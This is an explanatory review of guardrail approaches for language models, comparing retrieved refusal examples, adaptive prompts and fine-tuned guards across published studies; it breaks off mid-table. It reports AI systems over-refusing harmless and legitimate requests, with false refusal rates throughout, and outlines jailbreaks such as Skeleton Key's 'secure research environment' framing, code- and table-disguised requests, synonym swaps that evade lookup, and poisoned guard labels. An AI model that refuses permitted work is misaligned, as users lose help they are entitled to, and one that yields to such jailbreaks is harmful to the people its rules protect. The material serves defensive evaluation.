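# Retrieved context and adaptive prompts compared with fine-tuning for keeping language model outputs safe

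## Where a safety rule can be put in a language model system

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Companies build assistants on these models and want the assistants to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with fraud. Developers get those refusals in two broad ways. They can change what the model reads with each request, by adding an instruction or a few examples of requests to turn down, or they can train the model further so that it refuses with nothing added. Researchers disagree about which way is better, partly because "guardrail", "retrieval" and "fine-tuning" overlap in meaning, which makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

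Suppose a bank finds that its customer assistant is telling people how to get gambling deposits past the block it offers on its cards. The bank wants the assistant to start refusing these requests the same day, but to keep answering customers who ask how to turn the block on. This case is invented, but *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a bank noticed gambling requests getting through. The paper describes how the security company Sangfor updates the safeguard it sells.

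### Which model, and which part of it

The bank could work on two models, the answering model and the guard. The answering model writes the reply that the customer sees. The guard is a separate model or classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that judges a request or a reply and can block it. Many systems have both. According to *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), training usually gives the answering model some general-purpose safety, and most companies that put a model into production also need guards.

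The bank could change the weights or the context of either model, which gives it four options. A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it produces. They stay the same from one request to the next. The context is the text the model receives: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and whatever else the software adds. The context window is the limit on how much context the model can take in at once.

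| | Change the context | Change the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Answering model** | Add an instruction, or examples of refusals, to what it reads | Train it on gambling requests paired with refusals |
| **Guard** | Add labelled gambling requests, or a written rule, to what it consults | Train it on gambling requests labelled "block" |

Changing the answering model's context is usually the quickest way to add a safety rule. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and go along with their worst impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late Sunday night, which dealt with much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. The bank would find replacing the model harder than OpenAI did, because no older version of its assistant refuses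 these requests and it would have to train one.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, here to make the model safer or a better guard. In the simplest form, the developer pairs requests with the replies it wants and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model produces similar replies. OpenAI follows this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. *SPIRIT* (2025) notes that direct preference optimization is another common second step.

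The bank could also train the guard instead of the answering model. Sangfor's guard is small, with 1.7 billion weights, and Ming and colleagues have automated most of the work of retraining it. Other language models use thirty or more examples of a new threat to write about 4,000 training items, half of them harmless. The retrained guard is ready in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process, but that is still slightly too late for tonight.

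The remaining option is to give the guard new reference material. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a guard that needs no training and compares each request with 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released a set of safety rules as prompt text for a guard. The word "context" fits OpenAI's rules better than kNNGuard's examples, which never appear as text in a prompt. kNNGuard compares the internal activity that a request produces in a model with the activity saved for the examples. Here, "context" means anything a safeguard looks up when a request arrives.

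Guardrails act when a request comes in and fine-tuning acts beforehand, but a fine-tuned guard does both. Sangfor's guard learned its rules in training and still has to run on every request, at inference time, which adds delay and computing costs. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort guardrails by six properties, including the stage at which they act and whether they need access to the inside of the answering model. They contrast guardrails with tuning-based defences because a guardrail leaves the answering model's weights unchanged. Training can still change the guard's own weights, however, and none of the six properties separates a guard that learned a rule in training from one that looks the rule up.

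Some guards belong in both columns of the table. *Opir* (2026) describes Llama Guard as a model fine-tuned on data in six harm categories that also takes its categories from a prompt, so a developer can change them by rewriting the prompt or by training again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard that the company fine-tuned to apply whatever policy the developer sends with each call. A policy is the set of written rules that say which content or actions are allowed. At Meta, Chen, Shen and colleagues (*Class-RAG*, 2024) built a guard that looks up labelled examples, and fine-tuned it to use them. They write that changes to the examples take effect in minutes to hours, while retraining takes several days to weeks. In the last two systems, the model learns to apply rules through training and gets much of each rule from the context. So for any guard, the bank should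 ask which part it would have to change to add a rule about gambling.

The answer also depends on what is new about the requests. The gambling questions use ordinary wording but concern a subject that nobody covered. A jailbreak is a request worded to get a model to give a reply that its developer wanted it to refuse. New jailbreaks mostly present a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form. For example, one that Ming and colleagues encountered rewrites requests in classical Chinese. To handle the gambling questions, the bank needs examples from one subject, including harmless ones. To handle the jailbreak, it needs examples in classical Chinese across every subject it cares about, also including harmless ones. Without those, the guard may come to treat classical Chinese itself as a warning sign.

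### How retrieval picks the examples

A bank that adds examples to the context soon has more than it can reasonably include, and most are irrelevant to any given request. The software therefore keeps them in a store, a searchable collection of examples, refusals or policy passages, and retrieves a few for each request.

The search compares embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a piece of text, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in space. The software multiplies the two lists together number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each arrow. A score of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little in common. Nearest-neighbour retrieval scores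 every stored item against the new request and keeps the few with the highest scores.

Here is a store of three examples, with invented scores for two new requests. Request A is "What should I call my poker deposit so the card block misses it?" Request B is "How do I stop my card from working in betting shops?"

| Stored example | Label | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I hide a casino payment from my bank?" | refuse | 0.88 | 0.71 |
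| "How do I switch on the gambling block?" | answer | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| "What papers do I need for a mortgage?" | answer | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The safeguard's decisions depend as much on which examples are stored as on how the search works. If it follows the single nearest example, it refuses A and answers B, as the bank wants. Without the second example, B's nearest neighbour is the casino question, and the safeguard refuses a customer who is trying to stop gambling. The bank could require a score of at least 0.8 before refusing, so that B is answered, but then a reworded version of A that scores 0.75 would be answered too.

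A safeguard can use the search results in two ways. It can calculate with the scores directly, as *GuardrailAgent* (2026) does when it rates a request by its three most similar stored jailbreaks. It can also add the retrieved examples, which are chosen to fit the request, to the prompt for a model to use. Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. This does not change the weights, and the effect disappears when the examples are removed. Developers can also write the examples themselves, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises including four to six short labelled ones in the policy.

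Safety retrieval means fetching items from a store to help a model refuse requests or judge whether text is safe. Class-RAG uses it for a guard model, fetching the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the answering model. It starts with 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and places up to four of the closest pairs before the user's question. Because every request in the store is paired with a refusal, even a harmless question arrives with refusals in front of it. Deleting the second and third rows of the bank's toy store would have the same effect.

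Most retrieval in commercial assistants has no safety purpose. When a customer asks about mortgages, the bank's software may fetch the current mortgage leaflet so that the model gets the rates right. This is task retrieval, which is what people usually mean by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It is easy to confuse with retrieval for safety because both use the same machinery, including embeddings, and put text in the same context window. But a leaflet doesn't indicate whether a request should be answered or refused, so task retrieval doesn't make an assistant safer. The documents may even weaken the assistant's refusals, though that would not be evidence against retrieving refusals on purpose.

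### Counting what gets through and what gets blocked

Suppose the bank tries out a guard on 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and counts the results.

| | Guard blocks | Guard lets through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests** | 90 | 10 |
| **Harmless requests** | 45 | 855 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guard blocks, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, here 90 out of 135, or 67%. F1, which Sreedhar and colleagues use, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.77 here. A false refusal occurs when a system refuses or blocks a harmless request. The guard blocks 45 of the 900 harmless requests, a false refusal rate of 5%.

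Attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that get a harmful reply, so lower is safer. It cannot be calculated from the table, because the answering model may refuse some of the ten harmful requests that got past the guard. If it refuses four of them, the attack success rate is 6%. Wang and colleagues therefore report the share that passes the guard separately.

Papers on jailbreaks tend to report attack success rate first, but readers can learn very little from it alone. A system that refuses every prompt scores a perfect zero, as *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) points out, and real defences can come close to that. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Self-Defend, which has a model reflect on a request before answering it. On the model Mistral-7B, it cut the share of unsafe requests that got an answer from 28% to 1%,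 but raised refusals of safe prompts from 0.4% to 80.8%. Those safe prompts came from XSTest, a test set whose harmless questions contain alarming words. Refusals of everyday user questions also rose, from 2.0% to 67.7%. Llama Guard on the same model refused very few harmless prompts (0.8% on XSTest) but let 25.5% of the unsafe requests through.

False refusals also occur without any added defence. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 12.2% of 2,390 legitimate conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition. A safety method therefore needs a test on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. General ability tests are not a substitute, because a model can remain good at arithmetic and still refuse to help a customer who wants to block a betting shop. In their Safety Context Retrieval experiments, Chen and colleagues measured attack success and performance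 in coding, arithmetic and general knowledge, but their result tables contain no false refusal rate.

Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how rare attacks are. If the bank's guard screens 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, it still blocks 90 of the harmful ones, but its 5% error rate on the other 9,900 produces 495 false refusals. Precision drops from 67% to 15% with no change in the guard. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports a comparable figure for real judge models, with the best locally run one reaching 22.7% precision when attacks make up 1% of traffic. Test sets in which half the items are harmful therefore make precision, and F1 with it, look far better than a bank would find them in use.

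Many guards produce a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which to block. A low cut-off blocks more attacks but also more innocent customers. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every possible cut-off, and the area under it summarizes the results in one number, with 1 as the best possible. Chen and colleagues at Meta chose this measure for Class-RAG because it focuses on the harmful class and so suits data in which the two classes are unequal in size. However, like precision, it depends on the mix of requests, and it averages over cut-offs that no bank would set.

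*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates support a conclusion about safety when they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly, and that published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions. Differences in how studies count repeated attempts can be enough to make their rates incomparable. Suppose each try at an attack has an independent 10% chance of working. A team that counts single tries reports an attack success rate of 10%, while a team that counts an attack as successful if any of ten tries works reports 65% for the same system.

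## The case for steering the answering model with retrieved examples and adaptive prompts

People who favour changing the context expect attackers to keep inventing jailbreaks, some of which will work on models trained before those jailbreaks existed. Chen and colleagues, who built Safety Context Retrieval, think no defence can generalize to every future attack, so they want one that a developer can extend as soon as an attack turns up. Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, in *AegisLLM*, likewise reject what they call the "train once, deploy forever" approach. Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model again after each new attack gets expensive, can make the model forget other skills, and multiplies the work for a company that runs several models. A bank with one assistant for customers and another for staff could instead protect both by adding examples to a single store.

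### Why fixed prompts miss new attacks

The first defences of this kind, from 2023, used the same text for every request. Self-reminders, from Xie and colleagues, add a sentence such as "Remember, you should be a responsible assistant". In-context defence, from Wei and colleagues, puts a few examples of refused requests before the user's request. It relies on in-context learning, which attackers can also use by filling the prompt with examples of a model complying.

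Chen and colleagues tested in-context defence against Skeleton Key, a jailbreak in which the user tells the model that it is in a secure research environment and should answer everything, adding a warning where needed. Without a defence, Skeleton Key succeeded 53.4% of the time, averaged over three models. The standard refusal examples cut this to about 41%, though they raised it from 42.9% to 48.0% on one of the models, Qwen. The researchers then replaced these examples with refusals of ReNeLLM, a jailbreak that hides a harmful request inside code or a table for the model to complete. Skeleton Key still succeeded 42.5% of the time, so examples of refusing one jailbreak did little to stop the other.

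Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found similar gaps. CodeChameleon, a jailbreak that disguises requests as code, had a 57.0% success rate on Qwen2.5-7B both with and without a fixed safety instruction. ReNeLLM, another jailbreak, succeeded more often with in-context defence (43%) than without it (27%).

Fixed text can also make a model refuse too much. Cai and colleagues found that self-reminders raised Llama-3-8B's outright refusal rate from 7.1% to 55.7% on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Manczak, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *PrimeGuard*, measured rates of only 1.6% and 2.4% on two other models with a different test set, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the model, the wording and the test.

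### Retrieving refusals that match the attack

Safety Context Retrieval chooses the examples separately for each request, from a store whose original 50,000 requests are plainly worded. When a new jailbreak appears, the developer rewrites some harmful requests in the form of that jailbreak. A model that answers a disguised request will usually refuse the plain version, so the developer submits the plain version and stores the refusal with the disguised request. Chen and colleagues added 100 examples per attack in their experiments, but they think tens would be enough. They recommend that a person check the refusals.

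When a user sends a request, the software puts the retrieved refusals below an instruction to answer safely and ethically. It introduces them as examples of what the model should not do.

Suppose someone uses Skeleton Key to ask the bank's assistant how to hide a casino payment. The bank could store a refusal of that request and refusals of Skeleton Key requests on other subjects. If another user later pastes the same text about a research environment, the search should find these examples even if the question is about forged documents.

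Chen and colleagues measured how many of the four retrieved examples came from the right attack. For ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key, adding 8 to 16 examples raised this share to nearly 100%, in stores of up to 50,000 items. The share was lower for an attack that translates requests into Marathi, which the researchers attribute to multilingual prompts already in the store. Skeleton Key is fairly easy to recognize, however, because its opening speech barely changes. Attackers can change their wording, and *GuardrailAgent* describes a test in which substituting synonyms helped jailbreaks get past a similar lookup.

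The main experiments used three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The table gives the average attack success rate across all three.

| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | In-context defence | Safety Context Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG-T (adds a string of odd characters) | 34.9% | 11.0% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| ICA (adds 50 examples of compliance) | 45.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
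| PAIR (a model keeps rewriting the request) | 33.3% | 21.9% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP (a model explores many rewrites) | 29.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Retrieval had the lowest average attack success rate across all seven attacks. The last three stand in for newly discovered jailbreaks, and the store held 100 examples of each, so those rows show how well the method stops an attack after someone has noticed it. The first four rows are a better guide to how well it works before then. For those attacks, the researchers describe only the original store of plain requests, which could match an attack's subject but not its disguise. Protection was still considerable, but PAIR succeeded about one time in six.

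The averages hide large differences between models. Skeleton Key's success rate fell from 52.0% to 10.2% on Llama but only from 42.9% to 32.6% on Qwen. With three retrieved examples instead of four, Qwen's rate was 43.9%, slightly worse than with no defence. The search almost always found the right examples for this attack, so Qwen probably did not follow them. The ReNeLLM result is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues list Qwen's rate with four examples as 15% in one table and 21% in another. Using the second table would raise the three-model average from 9.7% to 12.0%.

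Chen and colleagues also say that their method outperforms Rapid Response, which fine-tunes a safeguard on a few examples of a new attack. They took two of their simulated new attacks from its benchmark, but their tables compare retrieval only with self-reminders and in-context defence. They argue that Rapid Response protects only against new attacks, while the store also helps against familiar ones. Even if they are right, a developer still can't tell which method blocks new attacks more often. They also never tested the safety instruction without retrieved examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the instruction alone.

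The evidence that retrieval does no harm is weaker still. On a coding test, Qwen improved from 67.1% to 78.7%, while Llama dropped from 61.6% to 57.3%. In arithmetic, Qwen and Llama lost two to three points and Mistral gained 1.6. General knowledge scores moved by less than a point. Chen and colleagues attribute the changes they discuss to chance, but they report no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance.

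Even stable scores would not rule out false refusals. When the customer asks how to stop her card working in betting shops, the system could easily place four refused questions about gambling before hers in the prompt. The bank could also store harmless questions with helpful answers, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Writing advice for each request

PrimeGuard writes short advice for each request instead of searching a store. It aims to avoid what Manczak and colleagues call the "guardrail tax", the helpfulness a model loses when a developer adds a safeguard. They measured this tax on Mixtral-8x22B, a model with 141 billion weights. Adding a 15-rule safety policy to the system prompt raised the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 61% to 77%, but lowered average helpfulness from 4.17 to 4.14 on a five-point scale. Self-reminders raised the safe share to 85% and lowered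 helpfulness to 4.09.

PrimeGuard runs two copies of the same model with different instructions. The checking copy assesses whether answering a request would, might or would not break the safety policy, and writes a tip on how to respond. If there is no violation, the other copy answers using the tip, without seeing the policy. If the violation is clear, the tip tells that copy to decline politely. In doubtful cases, the checking copy checks its classification again and writes the reply itself. This second check might help the betting-shop customer, because her question mentions gambling but her purpose is to stop.

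Manczak and colleagues tested PrimeGuard on three models. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the model alone, then the figure with PrimeGuard.

| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | False refusals | TAP attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 61% → 97% | 4.17 → 4.29 | 0.8% → 0% | 100% → 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% → 97% | 3.99 → 4.01 | 0% → 10.4% | 100% → 38% |
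| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) | 76% → 98% | 3.88 → 3.74 | 12% → 20% | not reported |

On the largest model, PrimeGuard improved safety without any measured loss. On the smaller models, it caused more false refusals even where the helpfulness score held steady, so a helpfulness score alone can miss part of the guardrail tax. Mistral's 10.4% false refusal rate was 13 refusals, which implies that the test had only about 125 prompts. Mixtral's improvement from 0.8% to zero would then be a difference of one prompt.

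One PrimeGuard experiment tested the value of fitting the advice to the request. When the researchers replaced the tips with a fixed instruction to answer helpfully on Mistral-7B, unsafe replies rose from 48 to 59 and false refusals from 13 to 22. But PrimeGuard also depends on fixed text. Before classifying a request, the copy of the model that does the checking reads a set of worked examples that the model wrote in advance. Without these examples, the share of safe replies fell from 97% to 84%.

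A developer whose model already has strict safety training may gain less. Llama-3-8B on its own gave safe replies to 97.6% of the harmful requests and wrongly refused 8% of the harmless ones, about as good as Mistral-7B with PrimeGuard. However, TAP broke Llama 48% of the time, compared with 38% for Mistral with PrimeGuard. The researchers did not try PrimeGuard on Llama, so they cannot say how well the two approaches would work together.

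PrimeGuard also needs a model that follows complicated instructions. Manczak and colleagues saw fewer benefits in models with fewer than 7 billion weights, and in 1% to 5% of cases the checking copy's output was in a format the software couldn't read. PrimeGuard adapts to each request but doesn't learn from its mistakes, so if the checking copy misjudges a new jailbreak, it will probably misjudge it again unless somebody edits its policy or examples.

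### Revising prompts after mistakes

AegisLLM automates that editing with four agents, which can all be the same language model with different prompts. An orchestrator sends requests it judges safe to a responder, which answers them, and the rest to a deflector, which refuses them. An evaluator checks each of the responder's answers together with the request. If it finds a problem, the orchestrator reconsiders the request. The orchestrator and evaluator act as a guard, even when they share their weights with the responder.

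Cai and colleagues improve the prompts with DSPy, a program that runs an agent on requests people have labelled safe or unsafe and scores its decisions. DSPy then tries new instructions or different examples and keeps the ones that score best, without changing any weights. To defend against jailbreaks, the researchers used 50 harmful requests from a test set called StrongREJECT and 50 harmless ones from PHTest.

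On Llama-3-8B, AegisLLM cut the StrongREJECT score, which measures how harmful the replies are, from 0.078 to 0.038. Outright refusals of harmless prompts barely rose, from 7.1% to 7.9%. Llama Guard 3, a fine-tuned guard, achieved nearly the same StrongREJECT score but refused 13.9% of the harmless prompts. Two versions of Llama with extra safety training scored lower, at about 0.02, but refused about half of the harmless prompts. These results are probably the best evidence for adaptive prompts over training, but the comparison favoured AegisLLM because Cai and colleagues had tuned its prompts on samples from the same two test sets.

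They also tested how well AegisLLM adapts, using the 15 StrongREJECT attacks that worked best on the undefended model. Across all 15, it refused 60.7% of attempts after seeing five examples of each of five attacks, 67.0% with examples of ten attacks, and 73.0% with examples of all 15. False refusals on PHTest rose only from 8.7% to 10.3%.

Some of that protection must extend to attacks that AegisLLM had not seen. If each attack made up an equal share of the attempts, AegisLLM must have refused at least 41% of the unfamiliar ones, even if it refused every attempt that used the five familiar attacks. But Cai and colleagues do not report how many attempts it refused before it saw any examples, so it is hard to say how much it learned. Even after it had seen every attack, it refused fewer than three quarters of attempts.

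Hu and Hooi independently tested AegisLLM on Qwen2.5-7B. With AegisLLM, four kinds of jailbreak succeeded 1% to 4% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% on the undefended model. AegisLLM therefore works well outside its creators' own tests, at least against these attacks.

Hu and Hooi's system keeps a growing list of rules. After each reply, the model rates how harmful the reply was. If the rating is high and the request looked like a jailbreak, the model writes a rule about how the request was disguised, such as a rule to refuse harmful instructions wrapped in nested role-play. For later requests, the system identifies the disguise, picks up to two matching rules, and decides whether to answer or refuse. In one example, it used a rule learned from a story within a story about software exploits to block the same kind of story about firearms.

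The list starts empty, so at least one attack has to succeed before the system learns anything. On Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, attacks arrived in batches of 20, and the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after the first batch. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate over the whole test ranged from 0.4% to 3.5%, about the same as with AegisLLM. When Hu and Hooi gave the model every rule at once, it often failed to refuse, which supports retrieving only the relevant rules.

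False refusals increased as the list grew in Hu and Hooi's test, although their abstract says they do not. Qwen2.5-7B refused 3.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts with an empty list and 9.6% once it had rules for all four kinds of attack. Hu and Hooi blame the step that identifies disguises, which mistakes phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. That mistake causes no refusals while the list is empty, because there is no rule to apply, but a longer list gives each mistake more chances to cause one.

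Other researchers are extending the idea beyond single replies. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a system that uses records of past failures to revise the defences of AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) presents a system that tracks an attacker through a conversation and can delay or mislead them as well as refuse.

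### When refusal examples make a model less safe

Adding examples of refusals can backfire, depending on the instruction that comes with them. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two safety prompts. One gave the model a role ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant"), and the other gave it the task of providing helpful, accurate and safe responses. They then added three fixed examples of refusals and tried six jailbreaks on 520 harmful requests.

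| Model | Role prompt | With refusals | Task prompt | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answers | 90.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

Wang and colleagues report that refusals raised the share of safe replies by an average of 2.2 percentage points with the role prompt and lowered it by an average of 8.7 points with the task prompt. However, the first average excludes the reasoning model and the second includes it. Excluding it from both reduces the drop with the task prompt to 6.9 points, so the contrast remains but is somewhat smaller.

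They suggest that refusals reinforce a role but distract the model from a task. This is hard to reconcile with their account of attention, in which extra text leaves less attention for the original instruction. Both prompts are about the same length and come before the examples, so the extra text should reduce attention to both.

The result matters for Safety Context Retrieval because its instruction also begins "Your task is to provide". It still reduced attacks, perhaps because its examples fit the request, unlike the three fixed ones here. Chen and colleagues could test whether a role prompt works better by changing only that instruction.

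The reasoning model is a bigger concern, because example refusals made it much less safe with both prompts. Cai and colleagues also found that AegisLLM was worse at withholding information about fictional authors when it used a small reasoning model, and they suspect that such models make poor use of examples. Chen and colleagues tested retrieval only on models that answer without reasoning first, so a developer with a reasoning model would need to check that retrieved refusals don't make it less safe.

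## The case for guards that look up labelled examples

A guard only has to decide whether a request or a reply breaks the rules. A labelled example suits this job because it pairs a text with the decision the developer wants.

Examples can supply facts that a guard lacks. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks a music app for "songs like 'I Deserve to Bleed'". This is a song title, but a guard without that information may block the request. A stored request that mentions the song and is labelled "safe" would supply it.

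Examples can also settle what a rule means. Chen and colleagues, who built Class-RAG at Meta, note that people who label content often disagree about borderline cases, and that new products and countries bring different rules. Suppose the bank forbids helping customers "get around" its gambling block. It is unclear whether the assistant may tell a customer how long the block takes to switch off. Once staff decide, they can store the question with their decision so that the guard can treat similar questions the same way.

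A guard could learn the same distinctions by training on the same examples. The case for lookup therefore requires evidence that a guard can use new examples without more training and judge at least as well as a guard trained on them. The published tests give good evidence that lookup guards can be updated quickly, but much weaker evidence that they judge better.

### How Class-RAG scores a request

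Class-RAG dates from 2024, and several later guards were built on it or in response to it. Chen and colleagues tested it on prompts for image generators. They filled its store from CoPro, a dataset of such prompts grouped by concept. For each concept, they sorted the safe and unsafe training prompts separately into seven clusters each and kept the prompt at the centre of each cluster. This reduced 61,128 prompts to 7,050, about half of them unsafe. Llama-3-70B wrote a short explanation for each label.

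When a request arrives, Class-RAG takes four steps:

1. An embedding model turns the request into an embedding.
2. Search software finds the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, using the straight-line distance between embeddings.
3. The software builds a prompt from these four examples, their labels and explanations, and the new request.
4. A classifier based on Llama-3-8B reads the prompt and calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The probability of the token "unsafe" is the request's score.

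Safety Context Retrieval can supply only examples of refusals for a harmless question about gambling. Class-RAG avoids this because it always retrieves both safe and unsafe examples.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on items that each contained a CoPro prompt, its four retrieved examples, the correct label, a citation of the examples that supported the label, and a reason. The label comes first in the output so that the deployed guard can stop after one token. Class-RAG is therefore a hybrid of fine-tuning and retrieval, since its weights encode much of what CoPro counts as unsafe as well as how to use the examples.

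Stopping after one token saves time, but it limits the transparency that Chen and colleagues claim for their method. A developer can see which four examples the classifier received, but not which of them affected the score.

The stored explanations are also less reliable than they look. Llama-3-70B saw each label before explaining it, so it would justify a wrong label too. In one of the paper's sample prompts, "the surgeon's steady hand guides the scalpel, performing delicate surgery" is labelled "unsafe", supposedly because it might glorify self-harm. A nearly identical sentence about a surgeon's "confident hand" is labelled "safe". In another sample, the explanation for an unsafe example is "fail to query metagen", apparently a software error message.

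### What new examples add

Chen and colleagues scored each guard by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. They compared Class-RAG with a Llama-3-8B guard without a store, which they fine-tuned on CoPro, and with WPIE, a much smaller classifier that Meta had trained on moderation data.

On ordinary CoPro prompts, Class-RAG and the fine-tuned Llama both scored 1.000. The researchers then altered the prompts in eight ways, including typos, extra punctuation and split words. Averaged over the original and altered versions, Class-RAG scored 0.938 and Llama 0.908. On a second set of prompts, meant to differ more from the training data, Class-RAG led by only 0.920 to 0.915, and Llama did better when the alteration split words or ran them together.

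The store mattered much more on two outside datasets. I2P++ mixes unsafe image prompts with captions of ordinary photographs, and UD comes from a study of unsafe image generation. Chen and colleagues added 991 safe and 700 unsafe examples from these datasets to the store without changing the weights. The table shows scores on unaltered prompts.

| Guard | I2P++ | UD |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, no store | 0.165 | 0.867 |
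| WPIE | 0.361 | 0.949 |
| Class-RAG with the CoPro store | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| Class-RAG with no retrieved examples | 0.377 | 0.959 |
| Class-RAG with 1,691 outside examples added | 0.791 | 0.985 |

The increase on I2P++ from 0.229 to 0.791 shows that the examples in a guard's store can greatly improve its performance without any further training. The developer may not need many examples, since adding 212 produced more than half of the gain, raising the score to 0.548.

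However, Class-RAG started from a very low score. Roughly 16% of I2P++ is unsafe, so a guard that ranked the prompts at random would score about 0.16, and the fine-tuned Llama did hardly better. Class-RAG also did worse with the CoPro examples than with none, so about a quarter of the later gain came from undoing the harm of irrelevant examples.

Class-RAG retrieves four examples even when nothing in the store is relevant. One sample request in the paper, written with spaces in the middle of its words, describes a clock tower behind a building. The retrieved examples were about an old storyteller, an old man with a cane, a dancer at a festival and a giggling child.

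The test was also easier because the new examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts. Chen and colleagues had set aside parts of I2P++ and UD for this purpose. Every safe item in I2P++ is a photo caption, so the retrieved examples may have helped the guard recognize captions more than they helped it recognize harm.

Most importantly, the fine-tuned Llama never saw the 1,691 examples. Its score of 0.165 against Class-RAG's 0.791 shows that having relevant examples helps, but not that looking them up works better than training on them. Chen and colleagues could have trained Llama on the new examples and tested it again. This would probably have taken little computing time, since the original training took less than 3.5 hours on one graphics processor.

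Altered spelling remained a problem even with the larger store. Class-RAG averaged about 0.677 on I2P++ across the original and altered prompts, and extra punctuation alone cut its score to 0.318. The paper's main table gives the average as 0.912, but the rows above it, the text and a later table all support 0.677. The 0.912 is probably a copying mistake, since it is the correct average for a different test.

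### When the examples contradict the weights

Chen and colleagues tested how much the examples control a guard's decisions by swapping every "safe" and "unsafe" label in the CoPro store and removing the explanations. A guard that relied only on its examples would have reversed nearly all its decisions.

Class-RAG did this for safe prompts, labelling 99.49% of them "unsafe". But it labelled only 12.29% of the unsafe prompts "safe", although their closest matches in the store now had that label. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's original safety training, which they think left the model with a memory of unsafe content. For unsafe prompts, this training usually overrode the retrieved examples.

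The results are consistent with a guard that labels a prompt "unsafe" if either its weights or its examples favour that label. With the swapped labels, it classified about 93% of all prompts as "unsafe".

If so, the bank would find it easier to add a prohibition than to lift one. Storing examples of disguised gambling payments should work well, but storing the betting-shop customer's question as safe may not if the guard has learned in training to treat any mention of gambling as harmful. The same problem could affect the song "I Deserve to Bleed". Chen and colleagues recognize this weakness and list better use of safe examples as future work.

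The test was extreme, though, because the false labels contradicted the ones the classifier had been trained on for the same content. A safe example might have more influence on a borderline request, where the weights don't strongly favour either answer. The lack of explanations might also have affected the result. Still, the near-total reversal for safe prompts shows that bad labels could do serious harm, including labels that an attacker added to the store.

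### A comparison on the same training data

Guo and colleagues at Apple ran a fairer test of whether lookup improves judgement. Their guard, ADRAG, also retrieves labelled requests, but it is much smaller than Class-RAG, with 395 million weights in its larger version. They trained three versions on a single dataset, WildJailbreak, and measured F1 on six test sets. The first version had no retrieval, the second was trained to use retrieved examples, and the third was also trained on misleading examples to make bad matches less harmful.

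| Test set | No retrieval | With retrieval | With retrieval and misleading examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| WildMix | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
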